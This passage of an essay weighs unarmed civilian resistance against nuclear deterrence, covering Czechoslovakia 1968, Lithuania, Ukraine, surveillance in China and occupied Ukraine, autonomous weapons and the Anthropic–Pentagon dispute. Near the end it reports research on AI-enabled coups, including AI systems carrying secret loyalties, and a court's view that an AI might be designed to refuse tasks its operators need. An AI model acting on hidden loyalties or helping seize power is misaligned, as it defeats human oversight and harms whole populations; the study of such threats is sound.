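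West German analysts tried to design an army that could defend but not invade. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Democratic Resilience* (Kaldor, Ossa and Vincent, 2025) describes a plan by Horst Afheldt to spread small infantry units with anti-tank weapons across the whole country. Unlike large groups of tanks, these scattered units would have offered no target worth a nuclear strike. Other analysts added some armoured units to support the infantry wherever the enemy's main attack came.

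The British Labour Party campaigned on a non-nuclear policy in the June 1987 general election. Its leader, Neil Kinnock, said in a television interview that a country without nuclear weapons could strengthen its conventional forces enough to make any foreign occupation "untenable". Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, treated this as an admission that Labour expected an occupation. *Poll tonic for Tories* (1987), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, put the Conservatives ahead by 44% to 32% soon afterwards. Labour lost the election for many reasons besides defence.

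According to Time's *Britain No More Free Nukes*, nearly 70% of Britons disliked Labour's promise to disarm unilaterally. In 1989 Kinnock changed the party's policy from unilateral to mutual restraint, saying that British disarmament should come with Soviet concessions. By July 1991 Labour promised to keep Britain's Trident missiles until disarmament talks ended, according to a Guardian report reprinted in *Labour retreats from unilateralism*. Britain therefore never tested the policy, and neither has any other nuclear power. The evidence comes from countries that had no nuclear weapons of their own when they were invaded.

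### Czechoslovakia, 1968

An early case was the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, which France and Belgium occupied in January 1923 to collect payments owed after the First World War. The peace treaty had left Germany with too small an army to fight them, so the government paid people there not to cooperate. Miners refused to dig coal for the occupiers, and railway workers refused to run their trains. The occupiers expelled, jailed and shot people. Hunger and ruinous inflation forced the German government to stop the campaign in September. The occupiers failed to detach the Rhineland from Germany or make the economic gains they wanted, and they left by 1925, after Britain and the United States arranged a new payment scheme. But Germany had suffered greatly, and Sharp did not count the outcome as a German victory.

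Czechoslovakia comes closer to what Drexler had in mind, because the invader had nuclear weapons. In 1968 the country's Communist leader, Alexander Dubček, relaxed censorship and began other reforms. On the night of 20 August the Soviet Union and its allies invaded to stop him, eventually using about half a million troops. The Czechoslovak government ordered its army to stay in barracks. The Soviets had prepared for a military fight and, according to *Civilian-Based Defense* (Raqib, 2026), expected to need four days to overcome the army and install a compliant government.

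The invaders soon held every important place, and the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had seized Dubček and other leaders. But they could not form a new government. Staff at the official news agency refused to announce that Czechoslovak leaders had asked for the invasion. President Ludvík Svoboda, under house arrest, refused to sign a document from the pro-Soviet faction. People took down street signs to confuse the troops and argued with soldiers who had expected to find a counter-revolution. Broadcasters on a hidden radio network told listeners to stay peaceful, called short general strikes and asked railway workers to delay a train carrying equipment to track down the network's transmitters. They also summoned delegates to an emergency Communist Party congress, which met secretly in a Prague factory and condemned the invasion.

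Within days the Soviet leaders were negotiating with Svoboda in Moscow. He insisted that they include the Czechoslovak leaders they had arrested in the talks, and on 26 August nearly all of them signed an agreement. Under its terms they could go home and return to their posts, but Soviet troops would stay and some of the reforms would end. Many Czechs and Slovaks saw this as a surrender and for about a week refused to accept it.

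After that, Moscow worked through the Czechoslovak leaders and gained one concession after another. The government restored some censorship, and in October it signed a treaty that let Soviet troops remain. In March 1969 crowds celebrating an ice hockey victory over the Soviet Union attacked Soviet property, which gave Moscow an excuse to demand more. In April the party replaced Dubček with Gustáv Husák, who reversed most of the remaining reforms. Soviet troops stayed until 1991.

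Unarmed resistance had delayed full Soviet control for about eight months, and Sharp thought this showed that it might be more powerful than military defence. An army would probably have lost much sooner. In Hungary in November 1956, Soviet forces crushed most of the armed resistance in about a week. Roughly 2,500 Hungarians died in the revolution, compared with more than a hundred Czechoslovaks in 1968. But Czechoslovakia was gradually defeated over the eight months, and foreign troops were in the country throughout.

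Sharp blamed the officials who gave in, and argued that the resistance was never beaten. This is probably fair to the population, but it also shows how an occupier can win. Moscow needed concessions from a few dozen leaders, not willing obedience from fourteen million people, and there were enough loyal Communists to replace the leaders who refused. Better preparation might have helped, such as a law invalidating any agreement signed by captive leaders.

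Drexler was right about what nuclear weapons could do in this case. The Soviet Union had thousands but still had to send an enormous army and then bargain. The case provides little evidence about deterrence, because nobody had prepared the resistance beforehand, so Moscow could not have taken it into account.

Sharp found a possible example of deterrence in Poland in 1980, when the Soviet Union was considering an invasion to suppress the Solidarity trade union. Soviet sources told The Washington Post that so many reservists near the border had deserted during the mobilisation that it was impossible to punish them. Memories of 1968 may also have made Soviet leaders more cautious. But this evidence is thin, and Moscow got much of what it wanted in December 1981, when the Polish army itself imposed martial law.

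### Lithuania, 1991

Lithuania was better prepared. It declared independence from the Soviet Union in March 1990, and its new defence department studied nonviolent methods. The department's head, Audrius Butkevičius, used Sharp's (1990) book advocating civilian-based defence, and reportedly said he would rather have the book than an atomic bomb.

In January 1991 Soviet forces began seizing public buildings in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. On 13 January they took the television tower from an unarmed crowd, and fourteen civilians died. A pro-Soviet "National Salvation Committee" announced that it had taken power, but hardly anyone obeyed it. Broadcasters carried on from the city of Kaunas. Tens of thousands of people surrounded the parliament, and the troops didn't attack it. In February about 90% of voters supported independence in a referendum, and parliament resolved that noncooperation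 would be the main form of defence if the Soviets occupied the country. The Soviet Union recognised Lithuania's independence in September.

The preparations probably helped, since people knew which authorities to obey and stayed mostly peaceful after the killings. But Lithuania was also lucky in its opponent. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted Western money and goodwill, and was not prepared to kill hundreds of people outside the parliament. Randle notes that resisters can find allies in an occupying country more easily when its society is fairly open. By 1991 the Soviet Union was open enough for huge crowds in Moscow to protest against the killings, and the Russian republic's leader, Boris Yeltsin, openly sided with the Baltic states. Lithuania gained recognition only after a failed coup in Moscow in August fatally weakened the Soviet government.

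The defence also included armed volunteers, who waited behind sandbags inside the parliament with hunting rifles and a few military weapons. They could not have held the building for long, but storming it would have killed more people and drawn more publicity.

### How often civil resistance works

The best-known statistics on civil resistance come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 large campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. They found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They attributed much of the difference to the number of participants, because many more people will join a strike than a guerrilla army.

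Chenoweth later extended the count to 627 campaigns up to 2019. *Rethinking Nonviolent Defence for the 21st Century*, an essay by the Canadian political scientist Richard Sandbrook, reports much the same pattern over the whole period, but worse results for nonviolent campaigns since 2010. In a 2020 article Chenoweth put their success rate in that decade below 34%, although violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. Governments have learned to divide movements and watch them more closely, including with digital surveillance.

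Most of these campaigns were against a country's own rulers, so they are weak evidence about invasions. A dictator's soldiers come from the society resisting them and may have relatives in the crowd, whereas a foreign army can go home if it loses, and its soldiers may not speak the language. Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolence had only a slight advantage in campaigns over territory, including those against occupiers.

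Sharp's own list of 34 cases of improvised civilian struggle has the same problem. Only six are about resistance to recent invasions and occupations. Four of those took place under Nazi occupation, which the Allied armies ended, and the other two are the Ruhr and Czechoslovakia. These cases show that unarmed people can frustrate an occupier, but there are far too few of them to give a success rate for national defence.

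### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine is the usual example of a country that suffered for giving up nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest strategic nuclear arsenal on its soil, with roughly 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. It also had more than 2,000 smaller tactical warheads, which went to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine had custody of the strategic weapons, and many of the officers who guarded them swore loyalty to Ukraine. But Moscow kept the codes and the command system needed to launch the weapons, so Ukraine could not have ordered a launch, though it could perhaps have obstructed one.

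In 1990 Ukraine said it intended to be free of nuclear weapons, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster. Many of its politicians became less sure after independence, when Russian politicians began to claim Crimea. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, money and promises about its security. The last warheads left in 1996.

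Russia, the United States and Britain signed the promises in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Under the Budapest Memorandum, they would:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence
- not use economic pressure to gain advantages over it
- seek help for it from the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons
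- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power
- consult if questions arose about these commitments

American negotiators deliberately offered Ukraine "assurances" rather than "guarantees", a word they reserved for allies the United States had promised to defend. No country promised to fight for Ukraine, and Russia could veto action by the UN Security Council. Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014, then sent fighters and troops into eastern Ukraine. When Ukraine asked for consultations, Russia did not attend. In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

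### Would the warheads have deterred Russia?

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Russia might one day try to reconquer Ukraine, that Ukraine could not afford a large enough conventional army, and that the United States would not promise to defend it. Former President Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it and doubted that Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept them.

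However, Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. The chance that it could retaliate (q in the earlier formula) was close to zero in 1994. To raise that chance, Ukraine would have had to replace Moscow's controls and learn to maintain or replace ageing warheads. It built missiles but had no factories for warheads or the material inside them. Its long-range missiles were designed to reach the United States and were badly suited to nearby targets in Russia, so the bombers' cruise missiles might have been more useful. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of the negotiations, has argued that Ukraine had enough expertise to make a deterrent eventually, but only at great cost.

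Ukraine's economy was collapsing in the early 1990s, and both Russia and the West would have opposed an effort to build a working nuclear arsenal. Ukraine might have lost most of its foreign aid when it needed it most, and Russia would have had a reason to attack before the weapons worked.

But twenty years passed between the memorandum and the seizure of Crimea. If Ukraine had kept its programme through the 1990s, it could well have had a usable arsenal by 2014, and that would probably have prevented an attempt to capture Kyiv in 2022. It is less likely to have saved Crimea, which Russian soldiers without insignia took almost without firing a shot. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after India had tested several. Kaldor and colleagues raise the same doubt about Narva, a mostly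 Russian-speaking city in Estonia, asking whether an American president would risk nuclear war if Russian-backed fighters seized its public buildings.

Besides giving up its warheads, Ukraine let its conventional army decay. It had inherited several hundred thousand soldiers, but in March 2014 its acting defence minister said that only about 6,000 infantry were ready to fight. A stronger army might have deterred Russia in 2014, so giving up the warheads only partly explains the invasion.

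### What stopped Russia after 2022

The forces Ukraine rebuilt after 2014 did the most to keep the country independent. They held Kyiv in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, when many Western officials expected it to fall, and Russia withdrew from the north by early April. Later that year Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. It failed to break through Russian defences in 2023, and Russia still held about a fifth of the country at the end of 2025.

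Ukraine could not have fought for so long without its allies. Western anti-tank missiles helped in the first weeks, although Ukraine's artillery was mostly Soviet-designed then. Ukraine later depended on Western shells, air defences, intelligence and money. When the US Congress held up new aid in the winter of 2023–24, Ukrainian gunners ran short of ammunition, and Russia captured the town of Avdiivka. Ukraine has since reduced this dependence by making large numbers of drones.

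Unarmed resistance mattered most where the authorities were weak or absent. Kaldor and colleagues write that in 2014 citizens thwarted attempts to take over administrative buildings in Odesa and Kherson, and that separatists succeeded only in Donetsk and Luhansk. They credit a democratic idea of Ukrainian identity that included Russian speakers. But in Odesa, 48 people died in street fighting and a fire that May.

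In early 2022 Ukrainians stood in front of Russian vehicles, changed road signs and marched in occupied towns such as Kherson and Melitopol. Many officials refused to work for Russia. Their refusal discredited Russia's claims that it was welcome and probably helped to delay the staged referendum in Kherson, which Russia did not hold until September. But Russian forces shot at demonstrators, abducted mayors and tortured suspected opponents, and within a few months open protest had mostly ended. Kherson remained occupied until the Ukrainian army freed it in November.

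Raqib, who runs the institution that Sharp founded, writes that Russia now deliberately keeps its soldiers from mixing with Ukrainians and rewards them for brutality. If so, Russia has learned from cases like Czechoslovakia, where the invading troops' morale suffered when they talked to the people they were occupying. Raqib wants more preparation in response, which would probably help with communications and with hiding people in danger. It is harder to see how training would protect a crowd from soldiers who are willing to shoot and whose government doesn't mind the publicity.

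Russia's nuclear weapons have had a mixed record in this war. President Vladimir Putin warned on the first day that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen. NATO countries sent no troops to fight and refused to enforce a no-fly zone, largely because they feared a nuclear war. Fear of escalation also made them slower to supply tanks, aircraft and long-range missiles.

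Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia has more than any other country, but Russia's threats to use them did not make Ukraine surrender or stop its allies from arming it. In September 2022 Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend them by all available means. Six weeks later Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson, in one of those regions. Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged bombers that Russia could use to deliver nuclear weapons.

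An American peace plan of November 2025 would have required Ukraine to stay non-nuclear, stay out of NATO and limit its army to 600,000 soldiers in exchange for another set of security promises. Ukraine objected to parts of the plan, including the limit on its army. The full-scale war entered its fifth year in February 2026.

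## Surveillance and automated force: whether a population can still resist

In Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet occupiers could not find the radio stations, rely on all their soldiers or govern without local help. Drexler's claim that a state with AI and nanotechnology could rule "even a nation of Gandhis" depends on machines removing all of these difficulties. The machines would have to find resisters, use force in place of soldiers, who might refuse orders, and do the population's work so that a strike would not hurt the ruler.

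A ruler might not need all of this. If the police can arrest every organiser early, there may never be a strike.

### Finding the resisters: evidence from China

The best statistics on surveillance and protest come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combes news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

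Police buy more of this technology after unrest, so the places with the most of it also tend to be the most troubled, and simply comparing places would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a place has a protest too. The researchers used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest in each prefecture, an area that usually includes a city and its surroundings, then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

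Where past police purchases of AI were one standard deviation higher, weather that favors protest had a quarter less effect on protests. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect was at least halved. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

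The effect is real but fairly modest. In the simplest version of the analysis, the main result is statistically significant only by a loose standard, though it meets the usual one after adjusting for population. Most of the unrest that the weather would have caused still happened. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They counted demands and threats as well as protests, and most of these concerned local grievances. A population trying to expel an occupier might be harder to discourage.

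In November 2022, after the Chinese government had spent years buying surveillance technology, people in many cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions. Police later traced some protesters through phone data and cameras, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably only one reason, as the virus was already spreading widely. Still, surveillance seems to help a government more with punishing protesters afterwards than with stopping a crowd that forms suddenly.

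Surveillance went much further in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. From 2016 the authorities fed information from checkpoints, phone searches and home visits into a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's phone app in 2019 and found that officers used it to investigate things like unusually high electricity use. Internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists released the same year show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

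That is close to what Drexler feared, but it took an enormous number of people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertised security jobs in Xinjiang in one year. The government also sent over a million officials to stay regularly with local, mostly Muslim families. Software picked out the names, but people did the visiting, arresting and guarding. The fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found may not apply there, because their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40% of the contracts in Xinjiang.

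### Resistance in occupied Ukraine

Russian-occupied Ukraine is a closer match for Drexler's argument, since a foreign state is using modern surveillance to hold land it has conquered. People still resisted openly in the first months. *Ukrainian Nonviolent Civil Resistance in the Face of War* (Daza Sierra, 2023) documented 235 unarmed actions across Ukraine between February and June 2022. The Christian magazine Sojourners reports that 148 of them were protests.

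Public defiance has since almost ended. The scholar Jade McGlynn told Meduza in *Ukrainian resistance to occupation has gone underground after years of brutal repression* (2026) that some of it was still possible in 2022 and 2023 but became increasingly impossible over the next two years. McGlynn described the controls in *Thresholds of Survival*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS. Almost all internet traffic now passes through points that the FSB, Russia's security service, can monitor. People have to give biometric data to get a SIM card. In September 2025 the Kremlin introduced Max, an app that combines messaging, banking and public services and shares its data with the FSB's monitoring system. By that month residents also had to take a Russian passport, leave, or become foreigners in their own towns.

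Taking a photograph can lead to an arrest. Sievil Veliyeva photographed pro-Ukrainian symbols in Melitopol for Yellow Ribbon, a movement that posts such pictures online. Russian officers worked out where she had been standing, searched the city's camera recordings and arrested her in 2024. She told The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* that they showed her printed images of herself from those cameras. An expert the newspaper asked to test the method took only minutes to work out where two of the movement's photos had been taken. In *Trust Is the Main Currency of Wartime*, an interview for the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), a member of the women's resistance group Zla Mavka would talk for only fifteen minutes at a time because the authorities watch for spikes in online activity.

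Organised groups have done worse than people working alone. Mariupol had a resistance network with coordinators chosen before the full-scale invasion. *The Trap Closes* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports that Russian forces screened around 150,000 residents within months, and that one captured member could expose a whole network. The people who lasted longest did not know one another and took instructions from Ukrainian-held territory.

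Surveillance is a serious problem for Sharp's civilian-based defence, which relies on open preparation. Russian intelligence draws up lists of activists, teachers and journalists before an invasion, and public training would make those lists easier to compile. A country could teach everyone the same basic methods without appointing leaders, but it would lose much of the coordination that made the first week of resistance in Czechoslovakia effective.

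Some researchers are more hopeful. *Nothing Is Forever Lost* (Ashour, 2025) describes a resistance that has matured since 2014, and *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine* (Hedenskog, 2026) repeats the view that it has extended its reach despite the surveillance. These researchers may well be right, because people involved in the resistance told McGlynn that only about 20% of its actions become public. But most of the surviving resistance is sabotage, assassination and spying. Someone who reports the position of an ammunition convoy can do great damage because a Ukrainian army is nearby to fire at it. If Russia had occupied the whole country, no army would be there to act on the report. The evidence is therefore less encouraging for a country that relies on nonviolent resistance than for one with an ally across the front line.

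It is hard to tell how much of this is due to machines. Gunfire and abductions had mostly ended open protest by the summer of 2022, three years before Max. Russia had detained at least 15,250 civilians by August 2025, and the ICDS article cites a UN finding that 92% of former detainees reported torture or ill-treatment. Informers also matter. Digital surveillance probably did more to make small acts dangerous and keep protest from returning than to end it in the first place. Much of the evidence comes from McGlynn, who wrote both the ICDS article and the CSIS report and relied heavily on people close to the resistance.

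### Soldiers who can refuse

Finding protesters does little for a ruler if nobody will act against them. In October 1989 East German security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed. But one refusal is rarely enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, so the Chinese leadership removed him and sent the army in anyway.

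*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human security forces restrain a government in two ways. The government cannot do too much harm to the population that its soldiers and police come from, and the soldiers and police can disobey. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied similar reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Coup plotters have always needed other people to help or at least stand aside, and AI systems might replace them. A head of state could commission military systems that obey only him. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole use of the most capable models. *AI-enabled coups* recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking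 them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best models.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the report suggested, without endorsing the idea, that leaders might react to such warnings by putting allies in charge of AI companies, and might also speed up the race with China. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) argues that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model reduce the number of people needed for targeted political disruption. But disrupting a government is much easier than running one. The post also predicts that such abilities will eventually spread to openly available models, and resisters could then use them against an occupier's cameras and drones.

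Machines might refuse orders too. Drexler thought AI systems could have parts that reject actions on ethical grounds. But this would protect people only if the ruler could not retrain the systems or replace them with more obedient ones.

Automation would probably make less difference to a foreign occupier than to a ruler facing his own people. Russian soldiers in Ukraine are not policing their own relatives, and few seem to have refused. Drones have nevertheless made it possible to coerce people from a distance. In May 2025 the UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, across the river from Russian positions. The attacks had killed almost 150 people, and thousands had fled. But humans flew those drones, and the attacks helped empty an area Russia did not control, which is very different from governing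 it. Exterminating a population, which Drexler also feared, would take far less automation than ruling it.

He argues that democracies should stay ahead, but doing so could weaken a check on their leaders. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between countries as a strong reason for governments to automate their armed forces. An army with few soldiers might help a democracy deter its rivals, but its leaders would then depend less on soldiers' consent.

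### Strikes against a ruler who does not need workers

How much a strike costs the ruler depends on how much of the economy needs the strikers. If a territory's output is worth Y, local workers are essential to a share d of it, and a share s of those workers strike, the loss is roughly

d × s × Y

Suppose, with invented figures, that output is worth 100 and local workers are essential to 60% of it. If half of them strike, the ruler loses 30. If automation reduces that share to 10%, the ruler loses only 5 when half of them strike. This calculation can understate the power of people in crucial jobs, since a few dozen engineers at a power station can stop much more output than they produce themselves.

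According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. Governments need those workers' taxes, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI produced most of the income, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in that position to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

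The comparison is helpful but has limits. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process, states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on keeping their citizens content. Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a healthy democracy, partly because it was already one when it found the oil. A government that doesn't need its people may still treat them well, but they have less power to insist on it, and a conqueror would have fewer reasons to be generous than their own government.

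*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they have AI progressing without interruption while humans lose power. This is a large assumption, because a regime that wrecks the society around it may struggle to improve its machines or even keep them running.

Even without AI, an occupier can stop depending on the local population by bringing in other people, long before machines can replace workers in general. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and do most of the work there. CSIS describes officials from Russia, Russian settlers and Central Asian labourers in occupied Ukraine, alongside Ukrainians who collaborate. Millions of the original inhabitants have left. The occupied economy works poorly and survives on subsidies, and many districts of Mariupol get water only once every three days. But Russia seems willing to pay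 for territory that produces very little, so a strike there would have limited effect even without automation.

### How many people an occupation takes

In 1995 James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, estimated that keeping order in the hardest cases, such as Northern Ireland, had taken about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. The invaders of Czechoslovakia had roughly 36 per 1,000 and still needed local officials.

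AI has already reduced some of this work. Software can transcribe, translate and search huge numbers of intercepted calls, so the automated listeners that Drexler imagined in 1986 now exist. The models of 2026 could probably do much of an occupation's paperwork. Much less of the physical work has been automated. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, compared with more than three billion human workers, and most of those robots stay in one place and do a narrow set of tasks. People still have to search flats, guard prisoners, mend power lines and deliver fuel. Drones need batteries, spare parts and technicians, and Russia gets many of its drone components from China.

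However, an occupier's machines don't have to be self-sufficient, because most of the technicians and factory workers could be in the occupier's own country, where the occupied population cannot ask them to strike. Those workers might still turn against a long and costly war, and foreign governments can cut off parts and money. Opinion outside the occupied country therefore matters even when the occupier does not care what the occupied people think. This protection is weak if the occupier has a powerful supplier that doesn't object to the occupation.

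As of late 2026, Drexler's claim is largely true of open, organised resistance if the state is also willing to torture people. It is not yet true of hidden resistance with outside help, and no state could run a hostile country mainly with machines. The most useful figure to watch is the number of people an occupier needs per 1,000 inhabitants to keep order and essential services going through a general strike. The count should include officials, technicians, informers and imported workers as well as soldiers.

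In a country of ten million, 20 per 1,000 comes to 200,000 people. That many are hard to recruit and replace, and some of them will have doubts. At 1 per 1,000, the occupier would need only 10,000 and could choose them for their loyalty. If it could manage with so few for a year or more, unarmed resistance would lose most of its power, and Drexler would be right.

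## Autonomous weapons: limits set by democracies and their companies

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Weapons of this kind for fighting an army, such as a drone that recognises a tank and flies into it, are much simpler than the machines it would take to rule a hostile population, which nobody has yet. Many democracies want a treaty to limit autonomous weapons, and some American companies have refused to help with them. Russia and Ukraine have been adding autonomy to their drones during their war, which provides some evidence of what a country would lose by going without these weapons.

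The definition is broad, and its critics think it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar, since the late 1980s. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would reserve special oversight for weapons that depend on modern machine learning and help choose targets or advise on the use of force. Older weapons follow simple rules and fail in fairly predictable ways, but a learned model may fail in unfamiliar surroundings without its operators noticing.

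### Rules and votes

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human "in the loop", though people often describe it that way. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is a safety procedure, and the United States has not given up any weapon by following it.

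The United Nations General Assembly has passed several non-binding resolutions calling for more talks on autonomous weapons. One passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia against and the United States in favour. Ukraine and Poland were among the 15 countries that abstained, perhaps because they expected to need such weapons against Russia. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution, which still passed easily.

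A binding treaty would most naturally come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia prevented the start of treaty negotiations at a conference that ended on 21 November 2026. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. A group of government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

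The failure of a worldwide agreement would not have surprised Drexler. But he expected democracies to want restraint and a repressive rival to refuse it, and on autonomous weapons the strongest democracy refused too.

### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software to pick out vehicles and people in the footage. People decided what to attack, so this was not an autonomous weapon, but in 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

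General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking American officer, applied the exposure argument to a single company in 2019 when he complained that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military while the company was turning down work for the American military. But other firms, notably Palantir, continued working on Maven, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among the AI systems that armed forces have deployed. Google's departure may have delayed the Pentagon by some months, but there is no public evidence that it left the United States weaker than a rival.

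In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, justified the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, with companies and governments that shared their values working together. Drexler made much the same argument in 1986. It doesn't follow that the earlier promise had done any harm, and Google also had a commercial reason to want defence contracts.

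### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A more serious dispute began in the autumn of 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

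The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts |
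| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
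| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures challenged there |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation challenged there |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

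The Pentagon mainly argued that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued more generally that a military cannot plan properly around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable, since commanders would not want to interpret a contract during a battle.

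Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human supervision, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The evidence showed that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin doubted that officials believed this. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential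 goods, and Michael had written on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The Washington court gave the government's fears more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, the government had made two designations under separate statutes, so one ruling did not cancel the other. The Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems, but it had lost the California case over the much wider ban on doing business with the company. The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November.

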